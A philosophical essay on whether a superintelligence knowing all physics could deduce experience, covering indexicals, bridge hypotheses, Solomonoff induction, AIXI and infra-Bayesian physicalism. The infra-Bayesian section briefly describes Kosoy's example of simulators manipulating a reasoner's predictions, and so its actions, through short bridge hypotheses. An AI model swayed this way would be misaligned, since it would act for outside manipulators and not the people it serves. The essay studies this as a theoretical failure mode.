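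The explanation fails if we replace "I" with a name or description. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry." If he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he also had to believe that *he* was that philosopher. And if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both facts, the description wouldn't have fitted him, though he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

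Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in his example essential because no other term can replace it. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he still maintains that there are essential indexicals in this sense.

His other examples concern times and places. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office until he realises that it is noon *now*. Two lost campers believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They might settle the matter by comparing the book's description of a lake with the lake in front of them, but that would rely on what they can see from *here*, which isn't in the book.

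### Two gods

A better guidebook would not solve the campers' problem. This follows from an example by David Lewis, who also defended the ability hypothesis about Mary. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), he imagines two gods in the same world, one on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each god knows every proposition that is true of their world, including those about the two gods, but neither knows which god he is.

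We can represent a proposition as a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. To learn a proposition is to rule out the other worlds, and the gods have ruled out every world but their own, *w*. To represent what they don't know, we need pairs that consist of a world and somebody in it. Each god still has two pairs left:

(*w*, the god on the tallest mountain) and (*w*, the god on the coldest mountain).

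Any proposition that is true of *w* is true whichever god considers it, so it can't rule out either pair. So a god couldn't work out which one he is from a third-person description, however long.

It doesn't follow that *w* contains a non-physical fact. Someone outside *w* who knew all the same propositions would know where each god lived and have nothing more to learn about either of them.

If P described two reasoners, a superintelligence might be unable to tell which one it was. This is why Chalmers and Jackson give their reasoner a "you are here" marker. They list the marker separately from the truths about experience, which suggests that they don't expect it to supply those truths.

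### Is Mary lost?

The example of the gods helps physicalists because it shows that someone can know every fact about a world and reason perfectly, yet still lack some knowledge. If Mary's ignorance is of this kind, the superintelligence might be unable to deduce what seeing red is like even if everything is physical.

According to the indexical account of phenomenal concepts, when Mary leaves her room and thinks that seeing red is like *this*, "this" refers to her own brain state, much as "here" refers to the place where she is standing. She couldn't have had the thought earlier because she wasn't in that state. Similarly, the lost hiker in another of Perry's examples can't correctly think "this is Gilmore Lake" while standing beside a different lake.

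The main objection is that other people can know what Mary lacks. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber argue that self-locating puzzles involve ways of thinking that people can't share. Other shoppers could know that Perry was making a mess, but only Perry could know it by thinking "I am making a mess". What Mary learns about red doesn't seem private in this way. Millions of people already knew it and can discuss it with one another.

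Mary could have no self-locating ignorance and still not know what red looks like. With a clock, a calendar and a map, she could correctly say, "I am Mary, I am in the black-and-white room, and it is noon on Tuesday." Conversely, if she later saw a red rose and then forgot who and where she was, she might still remember its colour.

Likewise, "Ruth is having an experience of blue" is true or false regardless of who considers it, so a superintelligence shouldn't need to know whether it is Ruth, or where it is in relation to her, to determine whether the sentence is true. The gods are ignorant only about themselves, whereas the superintelligence would be ignorant about someone else.

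The best reply drops the comparison with "I" and "here" but keeps the one with "this". People who have seen red have all been in the same type of brain state, and each of them can pick it out from the inside as "this type of state". They can therefore share what they know, and Mary can't gain that knowledge by learning where she is. On this view, the superintelligence already knows the fact about Ruth under a physical description and lacks only a way of picking out her state from the inside.

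The reply explains how the knowledge can be shared, but being in a state and thinking of it as "this" doesn't always tell you what the state is like. In her room, Mary can think "this blood pressure" about her current blood pressure and learn nothing about how it feels, if it feels like anything. The hiker who realises that this is Gilmore Lake learns which of the lakes in his guidebook he is looking at. Mary likewise learns which of the brain states in her textbooks she is in, but she also seems to learn what that state is like.

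Defenders can add that "this" presents the quality of an experience to the person having it, but doesn't present their blood pressure in the same way. They then have to explain in physical terms how it does so, and Chalmers's dilemma about phenomenal concepts applies again. The comparison with indexicals shows that a failed deduction isn't enough to refute physicalism, but it doesn't explain what Mary learns.

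### The robot with a new sensor

In the LessWrong post *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Lopez (2024) uses robots to defend a version of the indexical view and proposes that a reasoner should use two kinds of logic.

In 0th person logic, statements are true or false, and the meaning of a statement is a set of possible worlds. Suppose a world is a two-by-two grid of tiles, each red or white. There are 16 possible worlds, and the meaning of "the top left tile is red" is the set of eight worlds in which that tile is red. All reasoners in the same world should agree about whether the statement is true.

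In 1st person logic, a statement is Here or Absent for whoever is reasoning, and its meaning is a set of possible experiences. Lopez uses "experience" to mean a combination of sensor values, so the term applies even to a simple robot with no AI.

An example with three robots shows why a robot might need the second logic. Each has a red-light sensor, and two of the sensors are detecting red. A robot that knows all this, but has no reading from its own sensor and doesn't know which robot it is, can't tell whether "my sensor sees red" is true, just like Lewis's gods. In 1st person logic, "my sensor sees red" picks out the sensor readings that include red, and the robot only has to check whether its current reading is one of them.

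Now somebody adds a blue-light sensor to the robot. When the sensor is first active, the robot has an experience, in Lopez's sense, that is new to it, and it may have to extend its model of the world to explain it. It learns that blue is common in the sky. After studying light further, it may work out that there is a spectrum, design a green sensor, and expect another new experience when it attaches that sensor.

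Lopez thinks this resolves the puzzle about Mary. When she sees red, she gains 1st person knowledge but no 0th person knowledge. We don't need anything non-material to explain this, since we could build a robot that uses both logics. In a footnote, Lopez places qualia on the 1st person side but disclaims any attempt to explain what they are.

However, the two robot stories illustrate different things. None of the three robots can tell what its sensor detects, because it doesn't know which robot it is. If we destroy two and tell the third, it can work this out from its knowledge of the world. But a robot's first blue reading would be just as new to it if it were the only robot, so the novelty of blue isn't a matter of finding out which robot it is.

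The blue reading may not be very mysterious either. A robot with its own blueprints could work out beforehand that the new sensor would set a certain register to 1, and include that reading among its possible experiences. When the light came on, "my sensor sees blue" would change from Absent to Here, much as "it is noon" becomes true at noon. If Mary's discovery were like this, she would learn only that a state she already understood had arrived. Those who think she learns more will say that a list of sensor values leaves out what the experience is like. The robot shows that a purely physical system can have Lopez's 1st person knowledge, but we could tell the same story about a robot that had no phenomenal experience.

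### Are ordinary indexicals enough?

Several commenters doubted that we need a second logic. One suggested giving the robot a variable, X, for "which agent am I", so it could write "X's sensor observes red" and judge this true or false as usual. Lopez replied that the robot can't judge the statement until it knows what X stands for, and it may not know which agent it is. If the robot instead says that *some* X observes red, all the robots will agree, and the statement won't help any robot tell itself apart from the others.

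Another commenter, Epirito, said that "my sensor" is an ordinary indexical. By saying it, the robot in effect points at itself, which is no more puzzling than pointing at one of several identical rocks. Lopez answered that pointing at yourself doesn't specify your location from the 0th person point of view, because it refers to the thing you are trying to identify, and that 1st person logic is just a way of using yourself as the reference point.

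An onlooker can see which robot is pointing at itself, as Epirito says, but if all three robots do so at once, a robot that knows this still can't tell which of the three it is. Both sides accept Perry's point that the robot needs some way of referring to itself that a description of the world doesn't provide. They disagree mostly about whether to call this a separate logic. The robot also needs bridge hypotheses to connect its readings with its model of the world.

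Wei Dai, another commenter, asked about a case in which somebody will copy you, and show the original the letter O and the copy the letter C. They will then copy the copy, and show the three of you OO, CO and CC. What is the probability that you will see each pair of letters? Lopez suggested dividing the probability equally at each copying, which gives 1/2 to OO and 1/4 to each of the others.

In a follow-up, a commenter objected that this makes the answer depend on details that shouldn't matter. If both copies are made at the first step, each outcome has probability 1/3. If there are 999 copies at the first step, and all but one are deleted after seeing C, the probability of OO falls to 0.001. If seeing OO were unpleasant, you would have a reason to pay for hundreds of copies that would soon be deleted. The commenter added that every other known approach has problems too.

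### Freya in two rooms

Physicists have a version of this puzzle. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) imagine a machine that copies a woman called Freya. One copy wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room. Before the copying, Freya wonders which colour she will see.

Classical physics predicts that one copy will report blue and the other green, and observers can check this. But they can't check which colour Freya saw, because physics doesn't specify which copy to count as her. Jones and Müller conclude that any probability of Freya seeing green, from 0 to 1, is consistent with everything outside observers could measure. They call this sort of failure Restriction A, which means that a physical theory doesn't always give joint probabilities for what all the agents in an experiment will observe, and in this case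 the theory doesn't give a probability even for a single agent.

A natural suggestion is that Freya should give each copy equal probability, following a principle of indifference that the philosopher Adam Elga defends. Jones and Müller show what happens when we add this principle to physics. Suppose there are *N* laboratories, each with one Freya and one man called Wigner. In each laboratory, a fair coin is tossed while they sleep. If it lands tails, nothing happens, and if it lands heads, a machine replaces Freya with *M* copies of her. When *N* is large, about *N*/2 Freyas wake up after tails and *MN*/2 after heads, so each Freya should think

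Pr(tails) = (*N*/2) / (*N*/2 + *MN*/2) = 1/(*M* + 1).

With two copies, this is 1/3, but Wigner should still say 1/2. They know the same physical facts about the experiment but assign different probabilities to the same coin toss. Philosophers disagree about whether Freya should reason this way. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) points out that the principle is an extra assumption that does not follow from physics. He also asks what Freya should expect if there were infinitely many copies, each slightly less like her than the one before.

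Müller illustrates the problem with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and run a simulation of him after his death. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a convinced physicalist, laughs and calls this a non-question, since the patient already knows that a human being exists now and that a computer will run a simulation later.

Müller thinks the patient's problem involves more than indexicals. If the patient asked "Where am I?", the doctor could replace "I" with his name and ID number and look up where that person was. No such replacement tells him whether he will wake up in the simulation. Freya's case is similar. Before the copying, "the one I will be" may not refer to anyone in particular. After the copying, but before she opens her eyes, each Freya is like one of Lewis's gods, and there is a definite answer to which copy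 she is.

The doctor could therefore be right that there is nothing to know. Müller finds this unacceptable, because the patient has to decide what to expect and will presumably experience something or nothing. In his theory, algorithmic idealism, he treats "What will I observe next?" as the basic question and tries to answer it mathematically, without assuming that observers are fundamentally located in an external world. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the theory as an active research programme, not a settled solution.

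Even if Müller is right that third-person physics leaves something out, that something isn't what Mary lacks. In the slides *Algorithmic idealism: a first-person-first approach to physical reality*, Müller (2026) restricts his argument to "speakable" observations and says that it doesn't apply to qualia. Freya's problem would be the same if her blue and green rooms were replaced with rooms marked "1" and "2". She doesn't know whether she will see blue or green, but she knows what both look like. Mary may know that she is about to see red and still not know what it looks like.

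## How does a reasoner connect its model of the world with its own observations?

A reasoner needs bridge hypotheses to connect its model of the world with its own observations, however detailed the model is. It can't predict from a list of every atom's position in a room alone that anyone will see blue, or that a camera will register a certain number. It can make these predictions only by adding the hypotheses that some of those atoms make up its own eye or camera, and that a particular arrangement of them corresponds to a particular observation.

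A reasoner that knows which thing in the world it is still needs to know how that thing's physical states correspond to its observations. For example, a robot that knows it is the third robot from the left still has to know which of its many physical states counts as the reading "red".

The superintelligence would have needed bridges even to learn P by observation, so if it learned physics that way, it can't have started from physics alone. Physicists accept a theory because it predicts what they will see on their instruments, and those predictions depend on assumptions about how instruments, eyes and brains work.

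### Cai's nine tiles

Rob Bensinger gives a small example in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on LessWrong. An imaginary reasoner called Cai sees four patches of colour at a time, each of them cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen

CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY,

and it wants to predict the next four.

Cai assumes that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, black or grey tiles, and that each tile affects only the tiles directly beside, above or below it. It thinks it is the black tile in the centre. The four colours would then come from its four neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east.

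Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B has simpler physics, in which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. Its bridge is the same as A's, except that a grey tile to Cai's north looks cyan, as though it were black.

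Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. The table works through them, with w, b and g for white, black and grey. It leaves out the bottom row, which stays black throughout. (When a grey tile has several white neighbours, the swap turns all of them grey, apart from A's exceptions.)

| Step | Cai sees | Top and middle rows on A | Top and middle rows on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | www, wbg | www, wbg |
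| 2 | CYYY | wwg, wbw | wwg, wbw |
| 3 | CYCM | wbw, wbg | wgw, wbg |
| 4 | CYYY | wwg, wbw | gwg, wbw |
| 5 | not yet known | wbw, wbg | wgw, gbg |

At step 3, Cai sees cyan to the north. On A, the northern tile has turned black, whereas on B it is grey and only looks black. At step 4, that grey tile turns the upper left corner grey, out of Cai's sight. At step 5, the corner turns Cai's western neighbour grey. So A predicts that Cai will see CYCM next, and B predicts CMCM.

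Cai's choice of bridge therefore affects what it believes about the corners of its world and what it expects to see next. It couldn't settle on the physics before choosing a bridge, because the colours are evidence about both.

### Paying for bridges in bits

Until the next colours arrive, Cai can only compare how simple the two hypotheses are. One way to do this exactly is to measure the length of each description in bits. If *p* is the length of the physics and *b* the length of the bridge, then

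weight of a hypothesis ∝ 2^−(*p* + *b*) × Pr(data | physics and bridge).

Each extra bit in the physics or the bridge halves a hypothesis's weight. The last factor measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data. It is 1 for both A and B, since each predicts all four observations exactly.

Suppose A needs 40 bits for its physics and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 25 and 18. The totals are 50 and 43, so B gets 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of A. If these are the only two hypotheses, Cai should be about 99% confident that it will see CMCM. If it sees CYCM instead, the last factor for B becomes zero, which rules B out even though it is shorter.

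These numbers are invented, and the real lengths would depend on the language in which Cai writes its hypotheses. In an example this small, another language might well make A shorter. The choice of language matters less when the hypotheses predict different future observations, because Cai will eventually have the data to choose between them. If their predictions never differ, the language may permanently determine which hypothesis Cai favors.

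Bensinger shows what goes wrong if Cai penalizes complex bridges too little or too much. If the penalty is too small, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot and link each of the apricot's atoms separately to some complex experience. The physics would be very short, and the bridge would be little more than a list of everything Cai had ever seen. If the penalty is too large, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. It would believe in patches of cyan, yellow and magenta, and its bridge would be just the rule that whatever exists is what Cai experiences.

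The formula avoids both extremes by penalising each bit of the bridge hypothesis as much as each bit of the physics. It is hard to say why the two should be penalised equally. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger says that bridge hypotheses are awkward partly because we risk penalising one kind of hypothesis too much or too little relative to the other.

Programmers could avoid the problem by building in a fixed bridge that the reasoner can't question. Bensinger thinks this would be a mistake, because nobody is certain how perceptual states arise from the physical world, and a reasoner's hardware may change. People have been badly wrong about their own hardware. Aristotle, for example, thought the brain cooled the blood, and people needed microscopes and extensive study of anatomy to correct this error.

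An artificial reasoner might have an easier time. It could examine its transistors under a microscope and see that each has two voltages. It would then only need to find out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its own data. It would still need a bridge, but one only about one bit long.

### A reasoner outside its world

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, extends this way of weighing hypotheses to every pattern that a computer could produce. The reasoner's data are a string of 0s and 1s. It considers all the programs that could print such a string and gives a program of length *L* the weight 2^−*L*. It then discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data and gives each possible next digit a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it. After 0101010101, for example, a short program that prints "01" forever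 has much more weight than a longer one that prints those ten digits and then switches to 1s, so the reasoner favors 0 as the next digit.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of this method to a reasoner that also acts. It uses the same weighted programs to predict the effects of its actions, and chooses the actions it expects to lead to the most reward.

No real computer can carry out either procedure exactly. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the approach as an attempt to meet two plausible requirements about computability, and generalises an argument of Putnam's to show that the attempt fails. He also critically discusses the claim that the approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. Giving more weight to short programs can't by itself provide that foundation, because the preference for simplicity is what needs one.

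*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) criticizes ideal reasoners, which are free of the limits of real computers, for treating themselves as outside the world they model. It illustrates this with two machines, Alice and Everett, that take turns sending each other digits. Alice is the reasoner and Everett is everything else. Everett can affect Alice only through the digits she receives.

Physical events can affect a real machine without sending it data. If Alice can represent only exchanges of data, she can't consider the hypothesis that falling into a volcano would end her observations, or that somebody might edit her memory. Bensinger calls such reasoners Cartesian, after Descartes, who thought minds and bodies could each exist without the other.

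AIXI also can't consider any world that contains itself, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. A simplified version that a computer could run would avoid this problem. In the comments on his earlier post, Bensinger replies that this version still couldn't predict its own destruction, because it expects its data to continue forever and its destruction isn't a string of digits that it could predict.

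According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such obstacles, an agent that is part of its environment must use models that fit inside that environment and reason about itself as just another physical system. If a superintelligence that knows P is part of the physical world, then P describes its memory, which contains P, which describes its memory, and so on. Some of Bensinger's commenters point out that a program can contain a complete copy of its own source code. Others answer that the source code does not include what is in the machine's memory while the program runs.

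The regress doesn't arise if the superintelligence is outside the world that P describes. But then it can't find itself in the physical record, so it loses the best evidence it could have for a bridge.

### Is the bridge already in the program?

Defenders of AIXI argue that it would build its own bridge between its model of the world and its observations. One commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains that the program that best predicts AIXI's observations may first calculate S(*t*), the state of the world at time *t*. It may then apply a function *f*, the bridge, which finds AIXI's hardware in that state and reads off its input. The program's prediction is then *f*(S(*t*)).

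Solomonoff induction would also penalize the complexity of this bridge, without needing a separate rule to do so. If the physics takes *p* bits and *f* takes *b* bits, the whole program is roughly *p* + *b* bits long, so it gets about the same weight as it does under the formula. The program need not keep the two parts separate, so somebody reading it might not be able to tell where the physics ended and the bridge began.

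The same commenter notices a problem. Suppose AIXI stores its input as charges in a row of capacitors. Then *f* might be "the electric field at these points", which still has a value after an anvil has crushed the capacitors, so the program would go on predicting observations for a reasoner that no longer existed. Another function might return nothing once the capacitors were gone, but AIXI could never make an observation that supported this function over the first.

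V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, thinks a clever enough agent would learn about such things in the ordinary way, if it could do so safely. People start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries affect how they think. Bensinger grants that some crude fix might make AIXI's mistakes harmless in practice, but he doubts that one fix would cover everything a reasoner ought to know about its own hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in the same discussion, saying Solomonoff induction itself won't work as a foundation.

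The defence works well for observations that AIXI makes while its hardware works. It is weaker for what happens when the hardware stops working, and it doesn't address other observers. AIXI needs *f* only to predict its own input, so *f* may find AIXI's capacitors perfectly but return nothing sensible when applied to Ruth's visual cortex.

### Trying to do without bridges

If everything is physical, it may seem that a reasoner that completely understood itself wouldn't need bridges. Its observations are physical events, so once it had described them correctly, it would have nothing left to connect.

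Bensinger argues in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that learning requires both data and separate beliefs that change in response to the data. If Cai had no beliefs, it would see colours but never expect anything, and if it had no data, its picture of the tiles would never change. If it had both but no bridge between them, it couldn't learn from the colours because it wouldn't know which beliefs they supported.

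He doesn't conclude that data are non-physical, because a creature in a single universe can model it best with two kinds of representation. Lopez's proposal that robots should use two logics also combines two kinds of representation with a single physical world. The need for a bridge therefore doesn't support dualism, because it comes from how learning works and a reasoner would have it even in a purely physical world.

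Updateless decision theory is the only candidate Bensinger knows of for doing without bridges. A reasoner that follows this theory decides in advance what it would do in response to every possible input, instead of revising its beliefs as data come in. In one commenter's description, it starts with a copy of its own source code and some programs that might describe the world. It then tries to prove statements of the form "if my code responds to inputs in this way, the world will turn out like that". While working on such a proof, it may discover that certain transistors in the world behave exactly as its code does, even though no one has told it what a transistor is.

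The commenter admits that this method has a large problem. The reasoner has to state its goals in terms of the basic physics. Someone who wants paperclips knows what they look like, but not how to describe them in terms of quantum fields. So the theory still seems to need a bridge from the world to the reasoner's goals, even though it removes the one from the world to the reasoner's beliefs.

### Does simplicity favour some theories of experience?

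If we should prefer simple bridges, perhaps we can use simplicity to choose between theories of consciousness. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), another LessWrong post, reconstructs an argument of this kind from a talk by a writer known as cube_flipper. ("SI" is Solomonoff induction.)

Computationalists think that what it is like to be a brain depends entirely on which computations it carries out. Their opponents in this argument identify experience with some fairly simple physical phenomenon in the brain, such as activity in its electromagnetic field. The post calls these opponents physicalists, but "field theorists" is clearer, since many computationalists also think everything is physical.

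The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should believe what Solomonoff induction would believe.
2. To predict our observations, we need a model with three parts: a complete physics, a bridge that takes a region of space and time and returns the observations there, and a pointer to the region we occupy.
3. Computationalist bridges are longer than field theorists' bridges.
4. Field theorists' bridges fit our experience at least as well.
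5. Our theory of experience should be the same as our theory of the bridge.
6. So we should prefer field theories to computationalism.

With the pointer included, the exponent in the formula becomes −(physics + bridge + pointer), so a long enough bridge could make computationalism very improbable.

The third premise relies on the fact that computations don't appear in the laws of physics. To identify what a laptop is computing, a bridge has to specify which voltages count as 1s, how groups of 1s and 0s represent numbers, and what the program does with the numbers. Programmers often stack several languages on top of one another, which computationalists say makes no difference to experience. But a bridge that had to describe every layer would get longer with each one, whereas a field theorist could apply a single rule to the field.

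The post leans towards computationalism and says there is probably a simple general definition of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. A bridge could then use that definition instead of describing each layer. However, philosophers haven't agreed on a definition, and even a short one might be impossible to compute, in which case Solomonoff induction couldn't use it.

One commenter thinks that if people often moved their minds to new kinds of hardware, field theorists would need a longer bridge than computationalists. Field theorists would need a new rule for each kind of hardware, while computationalists could use the same rule for all of them. This argument assumes that people's experiences would stay the same after each move, which cube_flipper denies.

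Surgeons of the distant future might try to test the fourth premise by altering the field in someone's brain without changing its computations, but the patient's report couldn't settle whether computationalism or the field theory is right. By definition, a brain carrying out the same computations would produce the same report. Computationalists predict that the patient would notice nothing. If the patient reported noticing nothing, a field theorist could reply that the experience had changed and the patient was unable to tell.

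It is also unclear what counts as the data. Solomonoff induction works on a string of digits, so someone first has to translate experience into digits. Another commenter points out that a field theorist might include details of the field that a computationalist would leave out. If the two sides use different strings, Solomonoff induction can't be a neutral way to decide between them.

The second premise also makes a large assumption, which the post acknowledges. To predict its own data, a reasoner needs only a function from the whole world to those data. The argument splits this function into a pointer and a bridge that works everywhere, so that the same bridge can be applied to other people. It is reasonable to want this from a theory of consciousness, but the reasoner's own data don't require it. Someone could consistently accept a field theory for themselves and computationalism for everyone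 else, which the fifth premise is meant to rule out.

### Looking for your own code

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, tries to do without a separate bridge for each reasoner. Kosoy explains the problem with such bridges in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics may be short and elegant, but the rule that translates quantum fields into pixels on a particular camera is, in her word, "monstrous".

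A Cartesian reasoner can take absurd hypotheses seriously. Suppose somebody throws a towel over its camera. The reasoner might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. Physically, it would be bizarre for the laws of nature to depend on one camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the reasoner's data, so this condition adds only a few bits to the hypothesis.

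In Kosoy's stranger example, intelligent beings in another universe simulate the reasoner in order to manipulate it. They write the reasoner's observations into something easy to describe, like the spins of electrons, so the hypothesis that it lives in their simulation has a much shorter bridge than the true hypothesis does. If this makes the whole hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the reasoner will think it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The simulators can then influence what the reasoner does by changing what it expects to happen next.

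Kosoy wants hypotheses to describe the world from nobody's point of view. The reasoner searches the described world for places where its own source code is running and checks what input the code receives there. If the code receives input from a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the reasoner will see a red room.

The theory uses an operation called the bridge transform to define precisely what it means for a universe to run a program. The operation takes a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. It returns a joint belief about these two things and a third, which is what the physical world reveals about those outputs. Roughly, this third part represents which programs the universe is running.

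The test is to imagine that a program had a different output and ask whether the physical world would look different. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and that whichever digit it outputs appears on a screen 90% of the time, with the other digit appearing otherwise. The two outputs lead to different but overlapping predictions about the screen:

| Screen shows | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Overlap |
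|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.2, so the probability that the universe is running the program is at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The reasoner could be certain that the program was running if the screen always showed the right digit, but would have no reason to think so if the output had no physical effects.

Kosoy applies the same test to the red room. The reasoner imagines that its code, given the red room as input, raises its left hand, and then imagines that it raises its right hand instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world is running the code on that input.

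The transform fails with ordinary probabilities. A program counts as not running if its output could change while the physical world stayed the same, without contradicting the hypothesis. But a single probability distribution gives an exact probability to each output, so changing the outputs contradicts it regardless of what happens physically. The result would be that the universe counts as running nearly every program.

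The theory therefore uses sets of probability distributions. A reasoner that has no idea what a program will output can keep a set that includes every probability from 0 to 1. When it has to choose, it plans for the worst distribution in the set. This approach, called infra-Bayesianism, gives the theory its name.

### What the theory costs

A strange consequence is what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, which says that a reasoner of this kind can never prefer that a program not run. Its model of the world could always be a coarse version of a more detailed one that contains more programs, so it can never be sure that a given program isn't running. Since it plans for the worst case, it has to assume that any program it would like to prevent is running anyway. It could want there to be more happy people, but not fewer people in agony. Kosoy calls this the most controversial part of the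 theory and says she doesn't yet understand it well.

The theory also ignores how many copies of a reasoner exist, so it makes no difference whether the universe runs the reasoner's code on a given input once or 80 times. Kosoy defends this by arguing that copies can be hard to count. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear whether a single machine that calculates everything twice to guard against errors is one copy or two. Ignoring the number of copies would remove the incentive to pay for hundreds of short-lived copies of yourself, though many people will find it hard to believe that the number never matters.

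More importantly for experience, the theory commits its users to computationalism. Such a reasoner can value things only according to which programs are running and what they output, so it treats a simulated storm as equal to a real one. Anyone who agrees with Searle that a simulation of a brain might lack experience will think the theory leaves out something experience depends on.

The theory still relies on a bridge, but it replaces a long, specific rule about pixels with a short, general one: a reasoner observes whatever input its code receives from the universe. The general rule is a large improvement if it is true, but it is built into the theory and no observation could lead the reasoner to revise it, which is the kind of bridge Bensinger warned against.

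### From data to experience

All of these bridges connect a reasoner's model of the world to its data. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, "experience" means any internal fact that a reasoner compares with its hypotheses and uses to revise them. Bensinger adds in a note that he isn't assuming that every artificial scientist is conscious. For example, Cai's "experience" of magenta could be the number 2 in a register.

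A superintelligence that knew P could work out a bridge to that register. It would trace how a grey tile affects Cai's sensor, how the sensor changes the register, and how the register changes Cai's predictions. All of these steps belong to a third-person description. It could do the same for the signals that Ruth's brain uses when she concludes that the sky is blue. It would need a further argument to show that using data in this way comes with phenomenal experience, and with a particular experience. Without that argument, a reasoner could combine every bridge described here with the null bridge, on which no physical state corresponds to any phenomenal experience, without changing its predictions about the data.

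## If it could explain why people say they are conscious, would anything be left over?

A superintelligence that could explain why people say they are conscious might still have to explain their experiences, but it couldn't tell from the first explanation alone whether it did. Physics is causally closed if every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If so, the superintelligence could explain everything people say or write about consciousness without assuming that anyone had ever experienced anything.

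Realists about consciousness, who think phenomenal experience exists, say that explaining why people claim to be conscious isn't the same as explaining the experience. Illusionists say that nothing is left to explain once we have explained why people make that claim and why they are convinced of it.

### The problem about the problem

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes come with experience. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) asks instead why people think there is a hard problem. The explanation can mention neurons, computations or evolution, but not consciousness or anything equivalent. Otherwise, we could say that people find experience puzzling because it is puzzling, and we would still have the hard problem to solve.

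People say that a theory of the brain wouldn't explain how things feel, that the mind isn't physical, that Mary learns something, and that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers assumes these intuitions are widespread but admits there is little research on them. He cites a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, which found that people think science will have more difficulty explaining things tied to subjective experience than other things. Some people don't share the intuitions at all, and a good explanation should account for that too.

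An explanation of why people say they are conscious could be correct even if experience affects what they say. Suppose a non-physical mind controls Ruth's body by carrying out a computation in ectoplasm. P wouldn't be enough to predict her remarks, because something non-physical would be affecting her body. But a description of the computation would be enough, and it wouldn't have to mention experience.

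### The headless woman

In 1968, the philosopher David Armstrong compared our puzzlement about consciousness to a stage illusion. A cloth hides a woman's head, and because the audience can't see her head, she seems not to have one. Similarly, he argued, introspection doesn't reveal that experiences are brain processes, so we conclude that they aren't. But Chalmers points out that we don't usually make this mistake, for example when one person's head blocks our view of another's.

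Derk Pereboom and others compare introspection to colour vision. The visual system has to track which surfaces are alike without any information about their physics, so it labels them with simple qualities such as redness. The labels are useful whether or not tomatoes really have such a quality. Perhaps introspection labels our mental states in the same way. Ruth's brain would then represent her experience as having a simple, nonphysical quality because that is an efficient way to track states whose neurons it can't inspect. But as François Kammerer has emphasised, people can accept fairly easily that tomatoes lack the redness they seem to have, while finding it very hard to accept that their pains lack the hurtfulness *they* seem to have.

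Consciousness may also puzzle us because we eventually can't give further reasons for what we say about it. A robot that says there is a green object in front of it might explain that it is representing one. If we ask how it knows it is representing one, it may have nothing to add, and may treat its own state as something it simply knows. However, we also know what we believe without being able to give further reasons, and few people find it mysterious that they believe Paris is in France.

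Chalmers thinks the right account will combine several of these ideas with a sense that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. He concedes that in some ways this describes more fully what needs explaining but doesn't yet explain it. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz instead traces the puzzle to a particular way the brain processes sensory input. He argues that agents whose brains worked this way would find consciousness puzzling even in a purely physical world. A superintelligence that knew P would know which of these accounts, if any, was true of humans.

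### A program that can't name its colours

The programmer Buck Shlegeris built a few such mechanisms into software, at the suggestion of the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes the program. It "experiences" a colour when somebody gives it a number from 0 to 255. It stores the number, but it answers questions using a theorem prover that receives only the sizes of the differences between colours.

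The program can therefore report whether the first colour it detected was more like the second or the third. When somebody asks whether the fourth was number 20, it outputs "I don't know". It treats each colour as having some definite value but can't report what that value is.

Suppose it has seen colours 20, 21 and 148. An agent that stored the same three as 120, 121 and 248 would give the same answers, because adding any number *k* to every colour leaves the differences unchanged:

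(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*.

(The numbers wrap around from 255 to 0, so this still works when the total passes 255.) The program also believes that other agents find the same differences between colours as it does. If somebody asks whether two agents must have the same experience of a given hue, it answers that they may or may not, which is a simple version of the idea that your blue could be my yellow.

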